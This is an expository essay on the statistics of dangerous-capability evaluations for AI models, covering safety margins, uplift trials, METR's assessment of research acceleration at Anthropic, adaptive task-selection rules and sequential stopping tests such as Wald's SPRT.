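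The right margin depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad and the evaluator puts probability *q* on the model having crossed the threshold, the expected loss is *kq* from staying silent and 1 − *q* from raising the alarm. The evaluator should therefore raise the alarm when *q* is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is 5 percent if a miss is 19 times as bad. With a standard error of half a step and no other information about the model, the margin is then about 0.8 steps. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the margin grows only to about 1.2 steps, so a rough estimate of *k* is enough to choose a margin.

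Part of the margin allows for the model improving after the test, through further training or better tools. Extra runs reduce sampling error but won't shrink this part. If ability rises one step every four months and the next test is two months away, the evaluator should add half a step. Stelling and colleagues also favour margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Gekker and colleagues advise testing both at and near the threshold difficulty, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress towards it.

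### Do task scores track real danger?

A carefully placed cut point is still of little use if success on the tasks has little to do with harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, think current evaluations leave this largely unknown. Benchmarks test the model alone, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears, without anyone checking whether a person could use it. They argue for measuring uplift to human users directly, and recommend comparing three conditions:

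- people working with ordinary tools, such as web search;
- the AI model working alone;
- people working with the model.

The results for the model alone help to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. This ratio is easy to understand, but it treats a rise from 1 to 5 percent as equal to one from 10 to 50 percent. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has created a new capability. That sign is unreliable in a small trial, because even if none of 20 unaided participants succeed, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

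One proposal is to make trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, if 10 percent of people succeed unaided, detecting a fivefold uplift takes about 28 people per group, and detecting a twofold uplift takes about 325. If only 1 percent succeed unaided, even a fivefold uplift takes about 470 per group. Unaided novices almost always fail at most dangerous tasks, so the trials that matter most may also need the most people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had samples that were too small, lacked control conditions or used inconsistent methods.

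Uplift trials have a cut-point problem too. Researchers can't ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so they use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on such a task predicts performance on similar tasks, and give an *R*² above 0.25 as an example of a passing standard. A task that barely passed would leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in performance on the similar tasks unexplained.

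Because a trial can take months, nobody can run one for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using data from past trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift is worrying. The same data could validate a cut point. An evaluator would run trials with models of different abilities, find where on the ability scale the aided groups begin to do dangerously well, and put the cut point there. But with only a handful of trials, the relationship between ability and uplift would be very uncertain, and until a dangerous model exists, the evaluator would have to extrapolate. For now, evaluators rely mostly on expert judgment to link task scores to danger.

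### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. Anthropic defines doubling as one year's progress equaling two years' progress at the baseline rate. The rate must be double both what the company would expect and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. No set of tasks can test this, because the rate describes a whole company over a long period and depends on hiring and computing power as well as the models.

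Measures of individual productivity are a poor substitute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing (METR, 2026). Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

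These figures could all be compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who took no part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, which gave a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. A threshold of doubled progress might therefore correspond to a tenfold speed-up for each researcher.

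Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and it said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

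The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speedup.

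METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that share applies directly to the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That would still satisfy the second part of Anthropic's definition, which requires only that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling.

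Much of the case is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can partly check the index figures but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

Whether this amounts to crossing the threshold depends on the standard of proof. The index's central estimate is slightly below 2, so a rule that compared only that estimate with 2 would not have raised the alarm, but one that raised it whenever the interval included 2 would have. Anthropic had to make a similar choice in August. Its public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but Brinsa writes that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97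 from one of the private indicators and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing at that point, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

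### Fixed numbers or an overall judgment

People who want numerical cut points fixed in advance mainly worry about decisions made under pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people tend to rationalise when a release is close. He would still let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but wants the bar to be much higher than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross. Gekker and colleagues similarly think that disputes during the design of an evaluation do far less damage than disputes over its results. If reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, someone who picks the analysis after seeing the results can pick the figure they prefer.

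Those who prefer an overall judgment doubt that anyone knows enough to set the right number. Anthropic defends its reliance on reasoned argument by saying that it leaves flexibility in how to evaluate thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The best argument on this side is that a fixed rule can exclude the most relevant evidence. A rule based only on the capabilities index would have left out most of what persuaded METR, and one based on ExploitBench would have relied on a score that OpenAI's own testers distrusted.

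This argument is strongest for automated research. Even there, a company could commit in advance to a baseline period, a list of models to include and a method of analysis, which would limit its freedom to choose a convenient result. The case for a number is much stronger for cyberattack, where tasks can resemble real attacks. A company could set a cut point that triggers stronger safeguards by default, and depart from it only if it publishes its reasons before releasing the model.

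## Choosing the next task

With a difficulty scale and a cut point in place, the evaluator still has to decide which task to run first and which to run after that. An adaptive test makes these decisions in a loop:

1. Write down how probable each level of ability is before the run. These probabilities are the prior.
2. Use a selection rule to choose a task from the item bank.
3. Run the model on that task and record success or failure.
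4. Update the probabilities in the light of the result.
5. Treat the updated probabilities as the new prior and return to step 2, until a stopping rule ends the test.

Fields from psychology to physics use the same loop, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) describe in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the theory of choosing experiments by how much they are likely to reveal. Most of the difficulty is in step 2. A selection rule that measures ability very well can be a poor way to find out whether a model has passed a cut point.

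### Selection rules

Examiners used adaptive tests long before anyone had a statistical theory of them. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, guessed a candidate's level and started with questions to match. According to *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, he then gave harder sets until the candidate failed often, or easier ones if the candidate failed at the start. The psychometrician Frederic Lord worked out much of the theory in the late 1960s. In *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, Lord (1968) compared simple rules for choosing each question from the earlier answers and for scoring the result. In *The Self-Scoring Flexilevel Test*, Lord (1970) proposed an adaptive test that needed no examiner, because its difficulty adjusted automatically and test takers could score it themselves.

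The simplest rule is the up-and-down staircase, which works like the teacher's reading test but moves only one task at a time, up after a success and down after a failure. The sequence soon hovers around the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. A common variant moves up only after two successes in a row, so it hovers around the difficulty at which the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding twice in a row, or about a 71 percent chance of succeeding on each task. Other variants shrink the steps as the test goes on. Lord (1969) evaluated such rules in *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing*.

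A staircase needs only a rough order of difficulty, so errors in the estimated discriminations can't affect the choice of task. But it always moves toward tasks at the model's own level. If the cut point is the 16-hour task and the model's ability is 1, the staircase goes down to the 2-hour tasks and stays there, which only makes the estimate of the model's low ability more precise.

A more refined rule chooses the task with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate. If all tasks discriminate equally well, this is the task closest in difficulty to the estimate. Otherwise, the rule may choose a task that discriminates better but is further from the estimate in difficulty. A task with a discrimination of 2 that is one unit easier than the estimate yields 0.42 units of information, while a perfectly matched task with a discrimination of 1 yields 0.25. Truong and colleagues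 have built this rule into HELM, a widely used framework for evaluating language models. The rule makes good use of a limited number of runs when the aim is a score, but it too selects tasks to suit the model's estimated ability, even when that is far from the danger threshold.

For a threshold question, the evaluator can instead calculate each task's Fisher information at the cut point. The cut point doesn't move, so the ranking of the tasks is fixed before testing starts. The evaluator works through the tasks in that order, and the results affect only when the test ends. This method is barely adaptive, which lets the evaluator publish the order in advance and launch several runs at once.

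Testing at the cut point also makes the result depend less on the slope assumed for the response curve. Suppose the true slope, or discrimination, is 0.6 but the evaluator assumes 1. A model exactly at the cut point of 4 succeeds on 77 percent of 4-hour tasks, so the evaluator concludes that its ability is about 3.2, safely below the threshold. On 16-hour tasks the same model succeeds half the time whatever the slope, so the evaluator correctly estimates its ability as 4.

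### Expected information gain

The Fisher rules calculate information at a single level of ability. Rainforth and colleagues object that a rule based on the current estimate relies on a guess at the quantity the experiment is meant to find, and ignores how uncertain that guess is. Expected information gain avoids this by averaging over the abilities that are still plausible. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 used information theory to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge.

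Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For a run that succeeds with probability *p*, the uncertainty about the outcome is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If *P*(θ) is the chance of success for a model of ability θ, the expected information gain about ability is

*H*(average of *P*(θ)) − average of *H*(*P*(θ)),

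with both averages taken over the current probabilities for θ. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is now. The second is how uncertain it would still be if the evaluator knew the model's ability. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the ability, and only that part can teach the evaluator anything.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the second term matters. It used expected information gain to choose questions for language models playing Twenty Questions. In its example, the player must identify a famous man. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is highly uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain if the player knew who he was (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits. In a capability evaluation, a task with erratic grading is like the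 music question. Its outcome is hard to predict for every model, so it provides little information about any of them.

### One step of the loop

This example uses the same seven tasks, with a discrimination of 1 and a cut point of 4. If the evaluator believes that the model's ability is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the probability that the model has reached the cut point is 0.60.

On the 16-hour task, the chance of success averages exactly one half across the five abilities, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the evaluator knew the ability, an average of 0.75 bits would remain, so the expected gain is the difference, 0.25 bits. On the 4-hour task, the average chance of success is 81 percent. The uncertainty is 0.70 bits, of which an average of 0.55 would remain if the evaluator knew the ability, so the expected gain is 0.15 bits.

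The evaluator therefore runs the 16-hour task and updates the probabilities using Bayes' theorem. This means multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the observed result at that ability, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Ability | Prior | Chance of success on the 16-hour task | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
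| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

After one success, the probability of an ability of 4 or more rises from 0.60 to 0.84. After one failure it falls to 0.36.

Researchers who study perception have worked this way since 1983, when Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST, a procedure for finding, for example, the faintest contrast a person can see. In that field a "threshold" is the person's own limit, so it corresponds to a model's ability, not to a cut point. QUEST multiplies a prior by the chance of each response, as in the table, and places the next stimulus at the most probable value of the limit. *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (King-Smith et al., 1994) calculated how variations on the procedure would perform over up to 20 trials. Placing the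 stimulus at the mean of the distribution gave the most precise results, followed by the median and then the most probable value. Choosing the stimulus that minimised the expected variance after the next trial was slightly better than using the mean.

QUEST assumes that the response curve has the same shape under all conditions, that the person's limit stays constant during the test, and that trials are independent. Repeated runs of an AI model on one task break the last assumption, so each run needs a fresh task. Watson's *QUEST+*, a later version, relaxes the assumption about shape by also estimating the curve's slope and the lapse rate, which is how often the person carelessly fails an easy trial. This would suit AI agents, which sometimes fail trivial tasks.

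King-Smith and colleagues based their prior on a histogram of 18,944 limits measured earlier in their laboratory. Evaluators of AI models can base theirs on only a few dozen earlier models, and the next model will probably be stronger than most of them.

### Asking about the threshold directly

The gain of 0.25 bits is information about the model's exact ability. Some of it helps distinguish an ability of 5 from one of 6, which doesn't matter for the decision. Rainforth and colleagues point out that an experimenter can define expected information gain for almost any quantity of interest. Here that quantity can be whether θ is at least 4. The table compares the expected gains for exact ability and for this threshold question, using the original prior, and shows what happens if a run's cost is proportional to the task's length in human time.

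| Human time (hours) | Bits about ability | Bits about the threshold | Threshold bits per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

If cost is ignored, both versions of the rule favour a 16-hour task at first. After two successes on different 16-hour tasks, the probability that the model has reached the cut point is 0.95. The version that picks tasks for information about ability then moves up to a 32-hour task, because the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how far above the cut point the model is. The version that picks tasks for information about the threshold stays at 16 hours.

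For a yes-or-no question, expected information gain about the threshold is the best of these rules in principle. Fisher information at the cut point is a good substitute when the bank has plenty of tasks near that level, and it is easier to explain to outsiders. Expected information gain is worth the extra trouble when suitable tasks are scarce or differ a lot in cost. With only two possible outcomes and a short list of abilities, a spreadsheet can calculate it, although Rainforth and colleagues devote much of their review to how difficult that calculation can be.

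*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives expected information gain from one particular way of scoring forecasts, and other scores give other selection rules. One such rule chooses the run that most reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision, but it can fail badly if it looks only one run ahead. Suppose again that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the bar for raising the alarm at 5 percent. Starting from 60 percent, no single result on any of the seven tasks brings the probability below 5 percent. Every run therefore has zero value under the rule, and the alarm is raised at once. Yet five failures in a row on 16-hour tasks would lower the probability to 4 percent and clear the model.

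Expected information gain handles this case because it counts partial progress. But if the evaluator applies it one run at a time, it ignores the effect on later runs. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, note that an uninformative step is sometimes necessary to make later, more informative ones possible. For example, an evaluator might have to spend a week building a simulated network before getting any results from it. The evaluator can plan several steps ahead, or train a neural network on simulated experiments to choose steps based on the total information they yield, an approach that Rainforth and colleagues review. For a bank of ready-made tasks on one scale, looking further ahead probably helps little.

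### Information per unit of cost

When runs differ in cost, the evaluator should compare bits per unit of cost. The 4-hour task yields 0.15 bits about ability and the 16-hour task yields 0.25, but the 4-hour task costs a quarter as much, so it yields more than twice as many bits per unit of cost. The 2-hour task does slightly better than the 4-hour task on this measure. Shorter tasks are also more efficient for learning about the threshold. Four different 4-hour tasks together yield 0.35 bits about it, while one 16-hour task yields 0.19 for the same cost.

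This argument supports starting with cheap tasks more strongly than it supports relying on them. Using results on 4-hour tasks to estimate performance at a 16-hour cut point requires assuming the shape of the response curve. With a discrimination of 0.6, those results would place a borderline model nearly a full step too low, and more runs on 4-hour tasks would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong estimate. A sensible compromise is to use cheap tasks to identify models far from the cut point, and to require some runs at the cut point before clearing any model that might be close.

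Cost may not be proportional to length either. If setting up and checking each run adds a fixed cost equal to the price of a 16-hour task, the 8-hour task gives the most information about the threshold for the money. The evaluator can sometimes also pay for a more accurate measurement, for instance by having a second expert grade the result. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, analyses a general version of this choice, in which measurements are available at several noise levels, each with its own price.

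### Two formal versions of the problem

The rules so far assume one scale and one ability. Two lines of research drop that assumption and develop methods to find which of many conditions are above a threshold. Both provide mathematical guarantees.

Level-set estimation aims to divide a function's inputs into those where its value is above a level *h* and those where it isn't. It is used when measuring the function takes a lot of time or effort. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos and colleagues (2013) give the example of a sensor that travels around a lake to find where the concentration of algae is too high. In an AI evaluation, the inputs could be combinations of task difficulty and elicitation effort, the function could be the model's chance of success, and *h* could be one half. The result would be a map of the conditions under which the model usually succeeds.

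Their algorithm models the function with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar values. For each input, the model gives a range of plausible values. If the whole range is above or below *h*, give or take a small tolerance ε, the algorithm classifies the input accordingly. It then measures the unclassified input with the greatest "ambiguity", which is the smaller of the distances from *h* to the top and bottom of the range. With *h* at 0.5, a range of 0.3 to 0.8 has an ambiguity of 0.2. A range of 0.45 to 0.95 is just as wide but has an ambiguity of only 0.05, since the input is probably above *h*.

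Gotovos and colleagues proved that the algorithm finishes after a limited number of measurements and that, with a probability chosen in advance, it misclassifies only inputs whose true values are within ε of *h*. Halving ε typically requires somewhat more than four times as many measurements. They also extended the method to choose measurements in batches, which would help with agent runs that last for hours. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham et al., 2022) adapts similar selection rules to yes-or-no outcomes, which most agent tasks produce.

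The guarantee holds only if the function fits the assumptions of the Gaussian process. An AI model's success rate might instead jump when the AI gets a particular tool, and a smooth Gaussian process could miss that jump.

A thresholding bandit has a set of separate options instead of a smooth function. The options are called "arms", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each arm gives noisy results around an unknown average, and the aim is to use a fixed budget of *T* trials to find which averages are above a threshold τ. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, call this an "exam", as opposed to the "contest" of finding the best few arms. Locating a danger threshold differs from compiling a leaderboard in the same way.

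In a cyberattack evaluation, each arm could be a different route to the same harm, with its own supply of tasks at the cut point. The algorithm of Locatelli and colleagues tries every arm once. After that it always picks the arm with the smallest value of

√*n* × (|*m* − τ| + ε),

where *n* is the number of trials of that arm so far, *m* is its average result and ε is the tolerance. An arm gets more trials if its average is close to the threshold or if it has had few trials. In the long run, each arm's share is roughly proportional to 1 / (|μ − τ| + ε)², where μ is its true average.

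Suppose a model succeeds 10, 40 and 90 percent of the time on three routes, with the threshold τ at 50 percent and the tolerance ε at 5 points. Of 66 runs, about 54 would go to the 40 percent route and 6 to each of the others. A search for the model's best route would divide the runs quite differently.

Locatelli and colleagues proved that, with their algorithm, the chance of misclassifying any arm more than ε from the threshold falls exponentially as the budget grows. The rate depends on *H*, the sum of 1 / (|μ − τ| + ε)² over all the arms. They also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, even if it is given each arm's distance from the threshold. The evaluator doesn't need to know *H* in advance and can stop the algorithm at any time.

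However, the guarantee is too loose to set a budget with, so the selection rule is more useful to an evaluator. For the three routes, the formula guarantees an error below 5 percent only after about 8,500 runs, whereas a standard approximation suggests that about 65 runs would be enough for the middle route.

The evaluator also doesn't always need to classify every route. If one route is enough to cause the harm, the evaluator can conclude that the model has crossed the danger threshold as soon as one route is clearly above it, but needs evidence on all the routes to conclude that it hasn't.

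### How adaptive selection goes wrong

An adaptive test can do worse than a fixed battery if its assumptions are wrong, because those assumptions decide which data the evaluator sees.

As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, maximum likelihood gives an infinite or very large ability estimate for a model that has passed every task so far. A Fisher rule based on that estimate would jump to the hardest task in the bank after a single success. A prior prevents this by keeping early estimates finite. Starting with a few tasks spread along the scale also helps.

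A badly chosen prior does more lasting harm. Suppose a model's predecessor was weak, so an evaluator starts out 99 percent sure that the model has an ability of 3 and gives a 1 percent chance to an ability of 4. The model would have to succeed at eight 16-hour tasks in a row before an ability of 4 became more probable. An ability left off the list of hypotheses can never gain any probability. Kriz and colleagues similarly note that their method counts information only over the hypotheses it includes.

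A threshold search should therefore start with a wide prior that gives substantial weight to both sides of the cut point. The evaluator should repeat the final calculation with other reasonable priors, and keep testing if the answer changes. In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a term to the selection rule that favours uncertain areas, which gives some protection against a wrong prior. They show that the search then keeps exploring even if the prior is wrong, though this guarantee applies only in the long run.

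Selection rules can also overuse tasks whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so a task with a true discrimination of 1 and an estimate of 2 appears four times as informative as it is. In a large bank some tasks will have such errors, and a rule that selects the most informative tasks will favor them. The evaluator then gets less information than expected and reports too small a margin of error. If every chosen task's discrimination were overestimated by a factor of two, the true standard error would be twice the reported one.

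Small calibration samples make the problem worse. Katupputhur Ramprasath's *How Many Items Do You Really Need?* fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks, using results from 42 to 91 language models on each. A few items had estimated discriminations above 100 and dominated the information. At that value, a model's chance of success would rise from 1 to 99 percent within a tenth of a step. The paper treats such items as unusually diagnostic, and they did help reproduce the benchmarks' rankings. But when an item happens to separate the stronger models in a small sample perfectly from the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination has no upper limit, so many of these values are probably flukes. These items would be dangerous in a threshold search, which might base its answer on a handful of them.

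The main remedy is to put a prior on discrimination, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, or to give all tasks the same discrimination when there is too little data to estimate it for each one. Evaluators can also limit how often they use any one task and recalibrate as results from new models come in.

Choosing tasks partly at random also helps protect the task bank, because a task that is used often has more chances to leak into training data. Exam boards use random selection to stop the same questions from appearing in every session, and *Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing* (Su, Choe and Chang, 2025) develops a method for this. The loss of information can be small. In the seven-task example, choosing at random among the 8-, 16- and 32-hour tasks, instead of taking the most informative one, loses only 9 percent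 of the expected information about the threshold on the first run.

The most serious failure in searching for a danger threshold is never testing unusual routes to the same harm. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within a model but not about whether the model is right, so an adaptive experiment can get stuck repeating similar measurements. In their example of fitting a straight line, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never finds out that the relationship bends in the middle.

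Something similar can happen with attack tasks. Suppose most tasks in a cyberattack bank involve exploiting software flaws, and a few involve tricking employees into giving up their passwords. If the statistical model treats cyberattack ability as one number, and the password tasks have slightly lower estimated discrimination, the rule may never choose them. A model that is mediocre at exploits but excellent at deception would then pass as safe.

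The natural remedy is content balancing, which exam boards use to make sure that every candidate gets questions on every part of the syllabus. The evaluator lists the routes to the harm, sets a minimum number of runs for each, and applies the selection rule within those quotas. Random selection alone is a weak substitute. If one task in ten involves deception, four random picks have a 34 percent chance of including one, and it would take 29 picks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

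The evaluator also has to analyse the results by route, because an attacker needs only one method that works. A model that solves every task on one route and none on four others has an overall success rate of only 20 percent, but it could still help an attacker who uses that one route. Separate analyses need more runs, and testing several routes raises the chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator may want to repeat a surprising success on new tasks before acting on it.

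Quotas cover only the routes that someone has thought of. Part of the budget should go to people who look for new routes without following the selection rule, as OpenAI's testers did when they built new tasks for Astra. If they find a route that works, the evaluator can add tasks for it to the bank, give it a quota and resume the search.

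## Deciding when to stop testing

An evaluator who repeatedly chooses a task, runs it and updates the probabilities needs a rule for when to stop. Watching the results and stopping once they look convincing can raise the chance of a wrong verdict well above the level the evaluator intended.

### Why peeking inflates error

Suppose a model has ability 5, one step above the threshold of 4, and succeeds on 73 percent of 16-hour tasks. An evaluator who hopes to show that the model is below the threshold checks the results after every run. The evaluator stops and declares it below the threshold once the results are so poor that a model of ability 5 would do that badly less than 5 percent of the time.

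An evaluator who checks the results once, at a point chosen in advance, would wrongly clear the model at most 5 percent of the time. Checking after each of 20 runs raises that rate to 11 percent. Failures in all of the first three runs, or in four of the first five, are enough to wrongly clear the model. Each check is another chance for bad luck to make the model look weak, and an evaluator who stops then misses the later runs that could have corrected the error.

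The chance of a false positive keeps growing with the number of checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, points out that someone who keeps testing until a standard test reaches significance, with no time limit, will always find an effect, even if there is none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effects and checked the results every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The standard test's false positive rate rose far above the nominal 5 percent, while the rate for a test designed for constant checking stayed below it.

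One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI models. One of its stopping rules ends the test once a model's score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold. Planning the checks in advance suits agent tasks that the evaluator launches in batches. When results arrive one at a time, an older method is more efficient.

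### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for quality control during the Second World War and set out the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the model's ability is 3 or that it is 5. The range between them is the indifference zone, where the evaluator would accept either verdict.

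After each run, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the ability is 5, divided by their probability if it is 3. The verdict is "crossed" if the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, and "below" if it falls to a lower boundary *B*. Otherwise the evaluator does another run.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, meaning a "crossed" verdict for a model of ability 3, and let β be the chance of missing a model of ability 5. Every sequence of results that ends in "crossed" is at least *A* times as probable at ability 5 as at ability 3. Adding up all those sequences gives

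1 − β ≥ *A*α.

Every sequence that ends in "below" is at most *B* times as probable at ability 5, so

β ≤ *B*(1 − α).

Wald treated both as equalities, which ignores any overshoot past the boundary, and obtained

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

The number of runs appears nowhere in this argument, so the evaluator is free to check after every one.

On a 16-hour task, a success has a probability of 0.73 at ability 5 and 0.27 at ability 3, so it multiplies the ratio by *e*, about 2.72. A failure divides the ratio by the same amount. Each success therefore adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the ratio and each failure subtracts 1, so the evaluator only has to track the number of successes minus the number of failures.

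With an allowed false alarm rate of 10 percent and miss rate of 1 percent, the upper boundary is ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.3 and the lower is ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.5. The count moves in whole numbers, so testing stops with a verdict of "crossed" when there are three more successes than failures, and "below" when there are five more failures than successes. The table assumes that every run uses a new 16-hour task.

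| True ability | Chance of a "crossed" verdict | Average number of runs | Chance of no verdict after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 1% | 7 | under 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 10 | 5% |
| 4 | 63% | 15 | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 6 | 2% |
| 6 | over 99% | 4 | under 1% |

Rounding the boundaries up makes the test stricter than planned, with a false alarm rate of 4.9 percent and a miss rate of 0.6 percent. The shortest fixed-length test that meets the original limits takes 15 runs.

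The tasks can differ in difficulty. On a 4-hour task, a success adds only 0.26 to the logarithm and a failure subtracts 1.74, because a model of ability 5 should rarely fail one. The boundaries stay the same, so the evaluator can combine Wald's test with any of the rules for choosing the next task.

However, the results are a poor basis for a published score. A model of ability 5 has a 39 percent chance of reaching the upper boundary with three straight successes, which gives an apparent success rate of 100 percent. Shim (2025) notes in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* that stopping early is known to exaggerate estimates this way.

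### Why borderline models cost the most

For a model of ability 5, the count rises by an average of 0.46 per run, so it reaches 3 in about six runs. At ability 3, the count falls at the same average rate and takes about ten runs to reach the other boundary, which is further away. At ability 4, successes and failures are equally likely, so the count reaches a boundary only by chance, after an average of 3 × 5 = 15 runs, and the verdict is not much better than a coin toss.

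A narrower indifference zone would give more reliable verdicts close to the cut point, but it would require many more runs. Testing ability 3.5 against 4.5 takes about 20 runs if the model's ability is 4.5, 32 if it is 3.5 and 45 if it is 4. No stopping rule can avoid this, because models just above and just below the cut point produce nearly the same results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, similarly warns that separating two close models may take almost the full benchmark.

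The 1 percent limit on misses also applies only to models of ability 5 or more. A model exactly at the cut point has crossed the threshold by definition, yet this test would clear it 37 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants the limit to hold at the cut point can add a safety margin by testing ability 2 against ability 4. The same counting rule then works on 8-hour tasks, which are cheaper.

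Borderline tests can also take many runs. At ability 4, about one in nine needs more than 30, so the evaluator has to set a maximum and decide in advance how to count a test that reaches it. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, describe a version for online experiments at the software company Atlassian, in which a test that reaches its maximum length counts as finding no effect. That default is sensible for testing a new button on a web page, but it would be dangerous for a weapons threshold because unfinished tests would count as "not crossed". If tests still open after 20 runs count as "crossed" instead, the false alarm rate at ability 3 rises to about 10 percent, which is roughly the original limit.

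*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for checking whether changes to an AI agent have made it worse, includes "inconclusive" as a third verdict. This is more informative than a forced answer, but a safety policy still has to specify which safeguards apply while the result is inconclusive.

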